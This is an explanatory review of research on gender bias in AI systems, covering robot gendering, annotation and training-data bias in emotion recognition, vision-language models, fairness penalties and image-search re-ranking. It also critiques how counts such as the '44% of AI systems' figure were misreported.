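Perugia and Lisy conclude that giving a robot a gender is more harmful than useful, because it encourages stereotypes without making people like or accept the robot more. Ayanna Howard, one of the researchers behind the null result on competence, similarly argues in an interview with Science Friday that making a surgical robot male because most people picture surgeons as men reinforces the stereotype. She says users care more about whether the robot is competent, and she would let them choose its gender.

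Companies have a commercial reason to give service robots a gender. Perugia and Lisy found five further studies from 2021 and 2022, three of them about service robots. In one of the three, customers were more satisfied with a female robot, and in another, they were more willing to use a cooperative female robot than a competitive male one. In the third, people felt more comfortable with a robot of their own gender. Perugia and Lisy accept that customers may prefer female service robots but argue that designers need not cater to a preference that comes from discrimination.

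Neutral design may not work in practice. Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?* (2020) points out that people ascribe character to robots even when they know exactly how the machines work. Schiebinger (2019) describes the mixed signals of Pepper, which has a neutral name and a childlike voice but a narrow waist and legs shaped like a skirt.

People can also see a robot as male when its gender cues are removed. In a 2016 experiment with 144 participants, Jung and colleagues gave one robot a man's hat and another pink earmuffs, and left a third without gender cues. People rated the robot without cues as more male than the one in the hat. In another study, people saw no significant difference in gender between a "neutral" face and a male one. A company that removes female cues from all its robots could therefore end up with a range that customers see as mostly male, so it would need to test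 how people see a neutral design before selling it.

Designers could instead give robots a gender that goes against the stereotype for the job. In Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel's experiment, people were more willing to work with the robot again when its gender did not match the stereotype for the task, such as a female robot used for a stereotypically male subject. Tay and colleagues found that people preferred healthcare and security robots whose gender matched the stereotype. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so a company planning a female security robot would learn more from a trial with its own customers than from either experiment.

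## Experiments on where the bias comes from and what reduces it

A difference in how a system treats women and men can come from the labels people gave the training data, the mix of people in that data, or the model that learned from it. Tests of the finished system rarely show which of these is the cause. To find out, researchers have to change one stage, keep the others the same and see whether the output changes. To test a remedy, they have to compare the system with an otherwise identical one that lacks it.

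### Labels

In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021), Yunliang Chen and Jungseock Joo tested whether annotators label women "happy" more often than men who have the same expression. They used OpenFace to detect the two muscle movements that make up a smile, then compared the labels given to women and men with the same detected movements. The photographs came from two laboratory collections and three web collections.

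| Collection | Photographs from | Men labelled "happy" | Women labelled "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | Laboratory | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| CFD | Laboratory | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| ExpW | Web | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB | Web | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet | Web | 77.8% | 86.0% |

These figures cover only faces with both movements. The differences in the laboratory collections could be due to chance, but those in the web collections are too large to be. Annotators of the web photographs also labelled men "angry" more often than women with the same facial movements. Chen and Joo suggest that laboratory collections lack this bias because experts check them, while untrained people label most web photographs.

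OpenFace's own mistakes could also explain the pattern. Chen and Joo checked that it was about equally accurate for women and men and concluded that its errors could not create a gap. But they can if women smile more often in the photographs. Suppose women smile in 60% of them and men in 40%, OpenFace is right 88% of the time for both, and annotators label every real smile "happy" and nothing else. Among the faces that OpenFace marks as smiling, the share labelled "happy" would be:

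women: 0.60 × 0.88 / (0.60 × 0.88 + 0.40 × 0.12) ≈ 92%

men: 0.40 × 0.88 / (0.40 × 0.88 + 0.60 × 0.12) ≈ 83%

These annotators are perfectly fair, yet the gap is 9 points, about as large as the gaps in the web collections. The laboratory collections would show no such gap, because women and men posed the same expressions in them. Annotation bias is probably real, since psychologists have found it even when smiles were equally intense, but its size in these collections is uncertain.

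Chen and Joo then relabelled some randomly chosen "unhappy" men in ExpW as "happy" and some "happy" women as "unhappy", until both genders had the same share of "happy" labels for each combination of movements. They trained one network on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, and tested both on laboratory photographs in which 36.3% of each gender were happy. The first network labelled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men "happy", a gap of 5.7 points. The second labelled 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men "happy", a gap of 0.5 points.

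This shows that the training material caused most of the gap, but not that the labels did. The second network's training set had different labels and was also balanced, with equal numbers of photographs for every combination of gender and movement. Training a third network on a balanced set with the original labels would have separated the effects of these two changes.

### Training data

In *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*, Iris Dominguez-Catena and colleagues changed only the mix of women and men in the training data. They used FER+, a popular collection of small web photographs in which women make up 50.1% of the people but 36% of the angry faces and 61% of the happy ones. The researchers first balanced women and men within every emotion, then removed women or men from a single emotion in steps until none were left. They kept the share of each emotion constant,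 compared training sets of equal size, and trained ten networks on each mix.

| Emotion | People showing it in training | Men recognised | Women recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Men only | 81% | 52% |
| Anger | Half and half | 76% | 73% |
| Anger | Women only | 56% | 76% |
| Happiness | Men only | 89% | 78% |
| Happiness | Half and half | 88% | 88% |
| Happiness | Women only | 73% | 88% |

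Only the mix of faces in the training data differed, so it caused these gaps. Networks trained without any angry women's faces still recognised about half of the angry women in the test, so much of what they learned from men's faces also applied to women's.

Small imbalances had no visible effect. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues' safe range, converted to percentages, is about 44% to 56% women for anger and 38% to 62% for happiness. By this standard, FER+ itself has too few angry women, and its share of happy women is barely acceptable. These limits are rough, because results varied by several points between training runs and all came from one older network design. After balancing, the networks still recognised disgust more often in men, although there were too few disgusted faces for a reliable result.

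Researchers can't easily retrain a large vision-language model dozens of times, so the evidence for these models is mostly correlational. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in a collection of captioned web images. How often each gender appeared with particular words in the captions predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. This suggests that the data are a major cause, but the researchers did not test this by retraining the models on changed data.

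### The model

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied what models do when a picture does not show a person's gender. They used an image generator to make 60 pictures of faceless or obscured figures for each of 15 occupations, and a human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender. Three of the four models tested almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe what the person was doing, but when the researchers asked the models to guess "male or female", most of the answers were "male".

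| Occupation | Women in US workforce | "Male", Qwen2-VL | "Male", Qwen2.5-VL | "Male", LLaVA | "Male", InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
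| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

All four models guessed "female" more often for pilots than for hairdressers, which no familiar stereotype explains. Details of the pictures may therefore have affected the guesses. For example, if the image generator tends to draw faceless figures with a man's build, "male" would sometimes be a sensible guess. Real photographs gave similar results, but the researchers tested only construction workers and a mixed set of nurses and doctors, with ten pictures of each.

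They also examined the models' internal calculations. A model divides a picture into patches and passes them through a series of layers, each of which turns every patch into a new list of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers with those for gendered words such as "mother" and "husband", and took the 20 closest words for each patch:

score = (number of female words − number of male words) / 20

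The score for the strongest patches leaned female in the middle layers for florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, then fell sharply before the model answered. The score stayed male throughout for firefighters and construction workers. No occupation had a male score in the middle layers and a mostly "female" answer.

To test whether the middle layers of Qwen2-VL affected its answers, the researchers removed the part of each image patch's numbers in those layers that separates female words from male ones. "Female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. In a second test, they added a female signal to pictures from three occupations, and "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%. Adding random numbers of the same size changed almost nothing.

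The female signal in the middle layers therefore influences the answer. The removal test used only 20 pictures per occupation, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The researchers did not find the component that weakens the signal in the later layers, so the "suppression" in the title describes a pattern whose mechanism is still unknown.

Developers first train a model on a huge collection of data, then tune it to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. Qwen2-VL already showed the late fall in the female signal before this tuning, though more mildly than afterwards. The tuning seems to have strengthened the pattern without creating it, at least in this model.

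### A training penalty for the largest gap

Developers can penalise a model for its gender gap during training. Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, did this for emotion recognition in speech. In ordinary training, a model adjusts itself to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Their method adds a second term:

training objective = average loss + λ × (largest gap)²

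For each language, the method calculates the gap, which is the absolute difference between the average loss on women's speech and on men's. The penalty is λ times the square of the largest gap. If the gaps are 0.05 in English, 0.10 in German and 0.30 in Japanese, the penalty is λ × 0.30², or λ × 0.09. Using the largest gap prevents small gaps in two languages from hiding a large one in the third.

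The weight λ determines how much the penalty counts. It starts at zero and changes after each check on a separate set of recordings:

new λ = old λ + 0.5 × (measured gap − 0.02)

The method keeps λ between 0 and 10. Training can therefore focus on recognising emotions at first, and the pressure to treat women and men equally grows as long as the gap exceeds 0.02.

Pang and colleagues tested the method on 29,252 recordings of dialogue in English, Japanese and German, with seven emotion labels. They trained Qwen2-Audio, an LLM that accepts sound, and tested it with speech alone and with speech plus a transcript. The gap below is the average of the differences between women and men in accuracy, F1, hits and false alarms.

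| Training | Accuracy, speech only | Gap, speech only | Accuracy, with transcript | Gap, with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 5.5 points | 30.8% | 4.4 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.1% | 5.0 points | 54.8% | 3.4 points |
| Penalty, adaptive λ | 54.3% | 4.3 points | 58.7% | 3.5 points |
| Penalty, λ fixed at 1 | 37.9% | 3.7 points | 45.8% | 2.9 points |
| Penalty, λ fixed at 10 | 28.8% | 2.5 points | 31.0% | 2.5 points |

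Ordinary fine-tuning is the right comparison because it uses the same model and data without the penalty. Relative to ordinary fine-tuning, the adaptive penalty reduced the gap by 0.6 points for speech alone but increased it by 0.1 points with transcripts. The 1.4-point reduction with transcripts reported in the abstract is relative to an OpenAI model that the researchers had not trained on these recordings.

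Differences this small could easily be chance. The researchers report results from a single random seed, and with about 1,500 test recordings per gender, chance would typically move the difference in accuracy by nearly two points. In German, the model trained with the adaptive penalty had a 9.2-point difference in accuracy between women and men on speech alone, the largest in the benchmark. The penalty acts on the loss during training, and similar losses do not guarantee similar accuracy on new recordings.

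The adaptive penalty did not reduce accuracy. On speech alone, accuracy was 8 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, although it is hard to see why a fairness penalty would help that much, and luck in a single run may have contributed. The fixed penalties did lower accuracy. With λ at 10, the gap on speech alone halved, but accuracy fell by 17 points to below that of the untrained model, so the service became more equal mainly by getting worse for everyone.

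The adaptive λ may have stayed small, which would explain why it reduced performance so little and changed the gap so little. In the formula, a gap of 0.10 raises λ by only 0.04 at each check.

*EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 remedies for gender bias in speech emotion recognition, using training sets that ranged from equal numbers of women and men to a ratio of 40 to 1. According to Pang and colleagues' summary, reducing the gender gap often lowers accuracy, and the results depend strongly on the method and the mix of the data.

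### Re-ranking pictures of chief executives

A search company can reorder its results without retraining a model, much as researchers moved female musicians up lists of recommendations. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, Feng and Shah (2022) first examined whether such changes were still necessary. Google's results for "CEO" had been criticized after Kay and colleagues' study but now looked balanced. Feng and Shah searched for ten occupations on Google, Baidu, Yandex and the South Korean engine Naver, with and without "United States" in the query. They collected more than 18,000 pictures, up to 200 per query.

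On Google, the top results for "CEO United States" were almost all men. Even "chief executive officer" returned a different share of women than "CEO" did. Adding "United States" changed the gender mix on the other three engines too. In the University of Washington's account of the study, Shah compares fixing one query at a time to "whack-a-mole".

Adding a country to a query may also change the kind of picture that fits it. "CEO" may return mostly stock photographs, while "CEO United States" may return portraits of the heads of large American companies, most of whom are men. The share of women among all chief executives would then be the wrong baseline for the second query. Feng and Shah did not separate stock photographs from portraits of real executives, so their results don't rule this out.

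They measured bias with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the pictures match the workforce and grows as they diverge. If women are a share *t* of the workforce and *p* of the pictures, it is:

divergence = *t* × ln(*t* / *p*) + (1 − *t*) × ln((1 − *t*) / (1 − *p*))

If an occupation is 30% female and its pictures show 10% women, the result is about 0.15. Feng and Shah calculated this for the first picture, the first two, the first three and so on, then averaged the results, so the pictures at the top of the page have the most influence.

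They then tried three ways of reordering the pictures:

- Random swapping goes down the list and, with a set probability, exchanges each picture with a random one further down.
- Relevance-aware swapping does the same but is less likely to move pictures near the top.
- Fairness-greedy re-ranking keeps the first picture. At each later position, it finds the gender that is furthest below its workforce share so far and moves up the next picture of that gender.

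The table gives the average divergence for some of Google's results, with both swapping methods at their strongest setting. Lower is better.

| Query, plus "United States" | Original order | Random swapping | Relevance-aware swapping | Fairness-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.021 |
| Biologist | 0.138 | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| Software developer | 0.189 | 0.156 | 0.184 | 0.055 |
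| Nurse | 0.115 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.066 |
| Engineer | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.052 | 0.020 |
| Truck driver | 0.056 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.007 |

Swapping hardly helped for "CEO", and it made the results for nurses, engineers and truck drivers worse on average. It can move women up from further down the list, but only by chance. The university's account lists "CEO United States" among the queries for which all three methods succeeded, which overstates how well the two swapping methods worked.

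Fairness-greedy re-ranking beat both swapping methods for all ten occupations. It had an advantage because it targets the workforce share that the test uses as its baseline. Feng and Shah did not report how well the reordered pictures matched the query. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) measured this for other re-ranking methods and found a trade-off between relevance and fairness, with no method best at both.

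Fairness-greedy re-ranking also needs a gender label for every picture and a known workforce share for every query. Official statistics supply the share for "nurse", but not for "intelligent person", where Ulloa and colleagues found a gap of 20 points on Google. A company that used the method would have to choose its own baseline for such queries.

### Repairs that fail on the next prompt

The wording of a prompt can change a model's bias. Users often put a few worked examples in a prompt to show a model what they want. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) varied the gender of the people in these examples without altering the six models they tested. In one task, a model was given a picture of someone at work and had to choose between "his" and "her".

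Without examples, the model MiniCPM-o 2.6 was 27.5 points less accurate on women than on men. With eight examples that showed only women, it was 27.2 points less accurate on men than on women. A developer's correction for the original bias could therefore make the new one worse.

A model can also show bias on one test but not on another. Phi-3.5-vision had almost no gender gap when it wrote captions for one set of photographs, but its error rate was 13 points higher for men when it chose pronouns. When models answered questions about pictures, the gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the examples matter only if the answer contains gendered words.

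Some systems automatically pick the example photographs most similar to the user's picture. These examples were mostly of men because the pool contained more photographs of men, and balancing the pool removed only part of the resulting bias. Replacing the example photographs with computer-generated images reduced the gap in three of four models, but by less than one percentage point.

These repairs all failed because each changed the answer to one query or prompt, while the associations that produced the bias stayed in the model or the data. For example, three of the four models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested described florists without mentioning gender, but mostly called them male when asked to guess a gender.

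A search engine built on one of these models may match images using the model's internal numbers, without generating an answer. In a preliminary test by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, the closest matches to ambiguous pictures of florists and preschool teachers were 70% to 80% women. A search engine could therefore return mostly women where a chatbot built on the same model answers "male", and correcting the chatbot would not change the search results. The test used a small gallery that showed women indoors and men outdoors, so the matches may have depended partly on the setting.

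### Proxies for gender

Deleting the gender field from a system's data seems an obvious remedy, but other information can reveal gender. Suppose 80% of women and 20% of men follow a certain page, and a job board that does not know anyone's gender shows an advertisement to 10% of the page's followers and 50% of everyone else. The shares who see it are:

women: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

men: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%

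The page is a proxy for gender, and men see the ad more than twice as often. Even without such a proxy, ad delivery can favour men if women cost more to reach.

Proxies for gender can be very small details. Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed the colour of one item of clothing in their pictures and kept everything else the same. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue ones. Smirnov and colleagues tested classifiers on written posts without giving them the writer's gender, yet the classifiers made more errors on men's posts. Herbert and colleagues fine-tuned on gender-swapped captions, which changes only the gender words and leaves clues like these in place.

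Some remedies are meant to remove information about gender from a model's internal numbers. Chen and Joo tested one that trains a network so that a second network can't predict from those numbers whether a face is a woman's or a man's. The bias towards calling women happy fell to 78% of its original size in one type of network but rose to 108% in another. For image search, *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) reports that removing the features most closely linked to gender from CLIP's output reduced bias by only 18% to 24%.

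Chen and Joo had more success with a method that does not try to hide gender. During training, it penalises the network unless faces with the same muscle movements have more similar internal representations than faces with different movements. This encourages the network to classify a smiling woman and a smiling man the same way. The bias fell to 11% of its original size in one type of network and 36% in the other. The results varied considerably across five training runs, and the method relies on OpenFace to identify which expressions are the same, so OpenFace's errors can carry over into the network.

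Deleting gender data also makes the remaining bias harder to find. A company can't measure gaps in accuracy or representation between women and men without knowing or guessing people's gender. It could keep gender data out of the system that makes decisions but store it separately for testing, including checks on whether other data acts as a proxy for gender.

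## Reviews and counts of reported cases across applications

Most studies of gender bias test one kind of system, so claims about AI as a whole have to rely on collections of cases. A count from one such collection spread widely in 2026, usually as "44% of AI systems show gender bias". The collection included only systems that had already been reported as biased, so the count can't show how common gender bias is among AI systems in general.

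### What the 44% measures

The collection is the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender & Leadership's *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a public spreadsheet of documented examples. Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi, who developed it, summarised it in 2021 in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (SSIR). They had analysed "around 133 biased systems" dating from 1988 onwards. Of these, 59 showed gender bias (44%) and 34 showed both gender and racial bias (26%). The percentage is therefore:

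systems reported for gender bias / systems reported for any bias

The denominator includes only biased systems, though most readers will assume that it covers all AI systems, or at least a fair sample of them. The percentage can also change without any change in AI. If the centre added 67 systems biased only by race or age, the share with gender bias would fall to 59 / 200, or about 30%.

The spreadsheet suits its stated purpose of helping business leaders find examples relevant to their industry. It draws on journalism as well as peer-reviewed papers, and the centre invites readers to send in more cases. It is reasonable evidence that gender bias has appeared in many applications, because a few well-documented cases in each of several fields, such as hiring, credit and voice recognition, are enough to establish that. It does not show how common the bias is in any of these fields.

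The article's breakdown by type of harm is also inconsistent with its count of 59 gender-biased systems. It lists 61.5% of them as allocating opportunities unfairly, but 36 systems would be 61.0% and 37 would be 62.7%. All six percentages in the breakdown fit a total of 117 systems, so they may describe a different set of cases, perhaps an earlier version of the whole list. Until the centre explains them, they are not reliable enough to quote as shares of the gender-biased systems.

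### How the word "biased" dropped out

In March 2026, *44% of AIs contain gender bias* (Donzel, 2026) called the five-year-old count a recent study. In June, UN Women's *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* (2026) described it as a study of "133 AI systems", without mentioning that all of them were listed because of a reported bias. A UN News article, *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* (Carmo, 2026), then used the count as evidence that the problem is widespread.

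By the end of June, Business Standard's *AI's Missing Inclusivity* (2026) had attributed the count to UN Women and described the systems as generative AI, although Smith and Rustagi published the count more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Vic Womens Trust's *Gender and AI* (2026) also uses the figure and cites UN News for it. A reader who sees the 44% figure in all five places could easily mistake it for five separate findings.

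UN Women also reports that about 20% of LLM responses were sexist or misogynistic when researchers asked the models to complete a sentence that began with a person's gender. The statement does not include the study's name, but the figure and the accompanying word lists ("home" and "family" for women, "business" and "salary" for men) match a 2024 UNESCO study of older models, in which the 20% applied to Llama 2. Open Magazine's *AI Isn't Neutral* (2026) presented the results as a new report about the models behind tools like ChatGPT and Gemini. An unfinished sentence about "a woman" is also far more likely to produce generalisations than an ordinary request, so the figure is weak evidence of what users usually see.

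### One source or several

*How AI Fails Women*, published by the Gender Equity Policy Institute in October 2026, covers economic opportunity, healthcare, criminal justice, AI-generated content, the design of consumer AI, and sexual deepfakes. The institute argues that the failures in these six areas form a pattern with "a common source", because developers train AI on the records of an unequal world. Systems then reproduce the stereotypes in those records, present the results as objective, and feed them into the data for the next generation of models.

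Its examples vary greatly in age and strength. In one, a breathless patient had a blood clot in the lungs, and GPT-4 ranked panic or anxiety higher as a diagnosis when the patient was a woman. This matches a swap test that Travis Zack and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, and OpenAI has long since replaced the model they tested. Another example is that one in twenty interactions with Robin Labs' driving assistants was sexually explicit, a figure UNESCO had already cited in *I'd Blush If I Could* in 2019.

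The criminal justice example is stronger because it compares predictions with outcomes. Validation studies of two tools that score a person's risk of reoffending found that women were rearrested less often than men with the same score. The tools therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's.

Unequal records are a plausible cause of the GPT-4 result, but they don't explain every case on the list. Companies choose to give assistants female voices, and people who make sexual deepfakes choose their victims. Ad delivery can also favour men because women cost more to reach, as Ali and colleagues' budget experiment suggests. The institute says that the mechanisms differ and need different remedies. Its summary lists only cases in which women are disadvantaged, so it doesn't show how often tests find no difference or find that men are disadvantaged, as Smirnov and colleagues found in writing.

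### What the systematic reviews cover

A systematic review should be less selective because it follows set rules for finding and excluding studies. For *Exploring gender biases in ML and AI academic research* (2022), Shrestha and Das searched Google Scholar and two computing libraries in December 2021. They found 192 papers and kept 120 after removing duplicates, papers they could not open, papers from before 2017 and papers that did not directly discuss gender bias in automated systems.

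Of the 120 papers, 48 discussed whether gender bias was present in particular applications. Language software was the most studied, with 14 papers, followed by face analysis. A total of five papers covered recommender systems, search and ranking, and only two covered systems used in government. Shrestha and Das suggest that language software gets attention because its bias is the most visible. They also argue that bias does most harm where people can't readily notice it, which would mean that researchers have studied some of the most harmful applications least.

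Not all of the 48 papers found gender bias. One of them, a 2020 study by Crockett and colleagues, found that a person's gender had no significant effect on the accuracy of lie-detection software. Shrestha and Das also cite Brandão's pedestrian study among papers on incidents of gender bias, although the average difference it found between women and men was not significant.

Their summary of Lambrecht and Tucker's work is misleading too. They write that women were shown "far fewer" science and technology job ads than men, but the study followed a single ad for careers information. They also leave out the likely explanation, which is that advertising to women costs more.

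The search method also favours positive results. Shrestha and Das kept papers whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "gender" and "bias". If a team tested a product, found no gender gap and mentioned this only in the body of the paper, the review would miss it. Perugia and Lisy reduced this problem in their review of robots by counting every outcome the studies had measured, including the many on which gender alone had no significant effect.

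This review predates the widespread use of LLMs, as does *Gender bias in AI-based decision-making systems* (2022), which points to a lack of information systems research on how to manage such bias. Both papers are therefore of little help with the systems most people now use.

### A hiring study with an average gap near zero

Even a perfect list of studies would be hard to count, because one system can be biased in both directions. *Automating inequality?* (*PNAS*, November 2026) is an example. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six LLMs wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, or 60 per model for each occupation, with the candidate's gender assigned at random. The researchers then had LLMs score the candidates and recommend salaries.

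| Occupations | Women's average score compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Under 10% women | About 2.7% lower |
| Over 80% women | About 2.7% higher |
| All 98 | Almost the same |

These differences are small, but they can decide who makes a shortlist. In a simulation of the first round of selection, women in occupations where under 10% of workers are women were 4.8 percentage points less likely to get through, according to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026).

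The models showed bias both when describing people and when scoring résumés. The Russian site SecurityLab reports that they more often described women as friendly and willing to take on extra duties, and that a classifier could identify the intended gender 81% of the time after the researchers removed names and pronouns. The models also scored an identical résumé differently when the stated gender changed. Asking them to be neutral made little difference, but asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

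Recommended pay followed a different pattern from the scores. When the prompt stated gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. When only a first name signalled gender, five of the six models recommended less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT-5.4 recommended more. Someone compiling a list of biased systems could therefore record this study as showing bias against women, bias against men or no bias, depending on the outcome and occupation.

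Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI quoted by SMC España, thinks the opposing gaps explain why earlier hiring studies had conflicting results. They are probably part of the reason, since a study of engineers and a study of nurses could produce opposite results for the same model.

If the gaps cancelled out, the average should be near zero, but several broad studies found an average advantage for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 LLMs favoured women across 70 professions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) covered 177 occupations that account for nearly half of US employment. An earlier version, with 27 models, reported that they favoured women over comparable men. The task must also matter, including whether the model scores one candidate or picks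 between two, and whether it wrote the résumé itself.

### Selection in testing and publishing

Researchers tend to test systems they already suspect, and journals and newspapers prefer a finding of bias to a finding of nothing. The effect on the published record can be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are biased. A test detects 80% of the biased ones and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others:

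positive results: 100 × 0.80 + 900 × 0.05 = 80 + 45 = 125

negative results: 1,000 − 125 = 875

If researchers publish every positive result and one in five negative ones, the literature will contain 125 positive and 175 negative results. A reviewer who counts them will find bias in 42% of the systems (125 of 300), when the true figure is 10%. More than a third of the positive results will be false alarms.

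Nobody knows how many negative results in this field go unpublished. Some are published, such as Imana and colleagues' mostly null findings for LinkedIn ads. A negative result can also be unreliable, because the test may be too crude to detect bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) points out that studies of résumé screening rarely check whether their method can detect bias.

### Repeated cases and shared parts

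Reports often repeat the same prominent cases. Startups Magazine's *AI bias is locking women out of tech growth* describes a report by a British parliamentary group that cites the recruitment tool Amazon abandoned, a case that has been public since 2018. The article also presents "the downgrading of women's LinkedIn posts" as an established example, although the evidence is mostly users' own uncontrolled trials.

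Gender Shades, which tested three products in 2018, is also cited often, including by SSIR and by Shrestha and Das. Ten reports that mention it still provide the evidence of only one study.

Different cases can also share a cause. Several studies of music recommendations use the same Last.fm records. The robot that Hundt and colleagues tested used CLIP, and researchers have also found gender bias in image searches that use CLIP. The Berkeley list includes two image datasets because algorithms trained on them show the same bias, so a dataset and a system trained on it could both count as cases.

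Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent cases a set is worth:

independent cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of cases, *m* is the number that share each model or dataset, and *ρ* is how strongly the results within such a group agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). If ten models each underlie six products and *ρ* is 0.5, the 60 products are equivalent to 60 / 3.5 ≈ 17 independent cases.

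When tools share a model, their reported cases are weaker evidence of how often bias arises, but the harm can be worse. If one employer's hiring tool marks a woman down, a different tool at the next employer may treat her fairly, but one that runs on the same model may mark her down again.

### A sample that would give a true rate

To estimate what share of systems is biased, researchers would need a complete list of a defined group, such as every résumé-screening product on sale in one country. They would then draw products from it at random, including ones nobody has complained about. A sample of about 384 independent products would put the estimate within five percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. If the products overlapped as much as in the example above, researchers would need about 1,340 of them.

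The researchers would then give every product the same test. They would decide in advance how large a gap counts as bias and report the gaps separately for each occupation, so that gaps in opposite directions would not cancel out. They would also need to report results for combinations of gender and race. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025) describes a simulation in which some systems discriminated especially against Black men, which a test only for bias against women would miss.

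To check the test itself, they would include some systems with a bias they had built in and some they had made neutral. Knowing how often the test errs, they could correct the result:

true share = (share testing positive − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example of 1,000 systems, 12.5% test positive, and the formula gives the correct answer, (12.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 10%. The formula works only if the researchers count every result, including the negative ones.

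Some studies already use parts of this design. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran the same test on 13 models, with 48,048 matched pairs of male and female résumés per model, and plotted every model's result whether or not it was significant. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) came closer to a true rate because they tested every system in a competition, not just those suspected of bias. The share of systems that favoured one gender was higher than in the Berkeley count, but the average differences were small, so reporting the rate without the size of the gaps would have greatly exaggerated the systems' bias.

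The researchers would also have to choose between counting products and counting people. If 10 of 100 screening tools are biased and those ten screen 80% of applicants, bias affects 10% of products and 80% of applicants. A regulator deciding how many companies to inspect needs the first figure, while an applicant would care more about the second.
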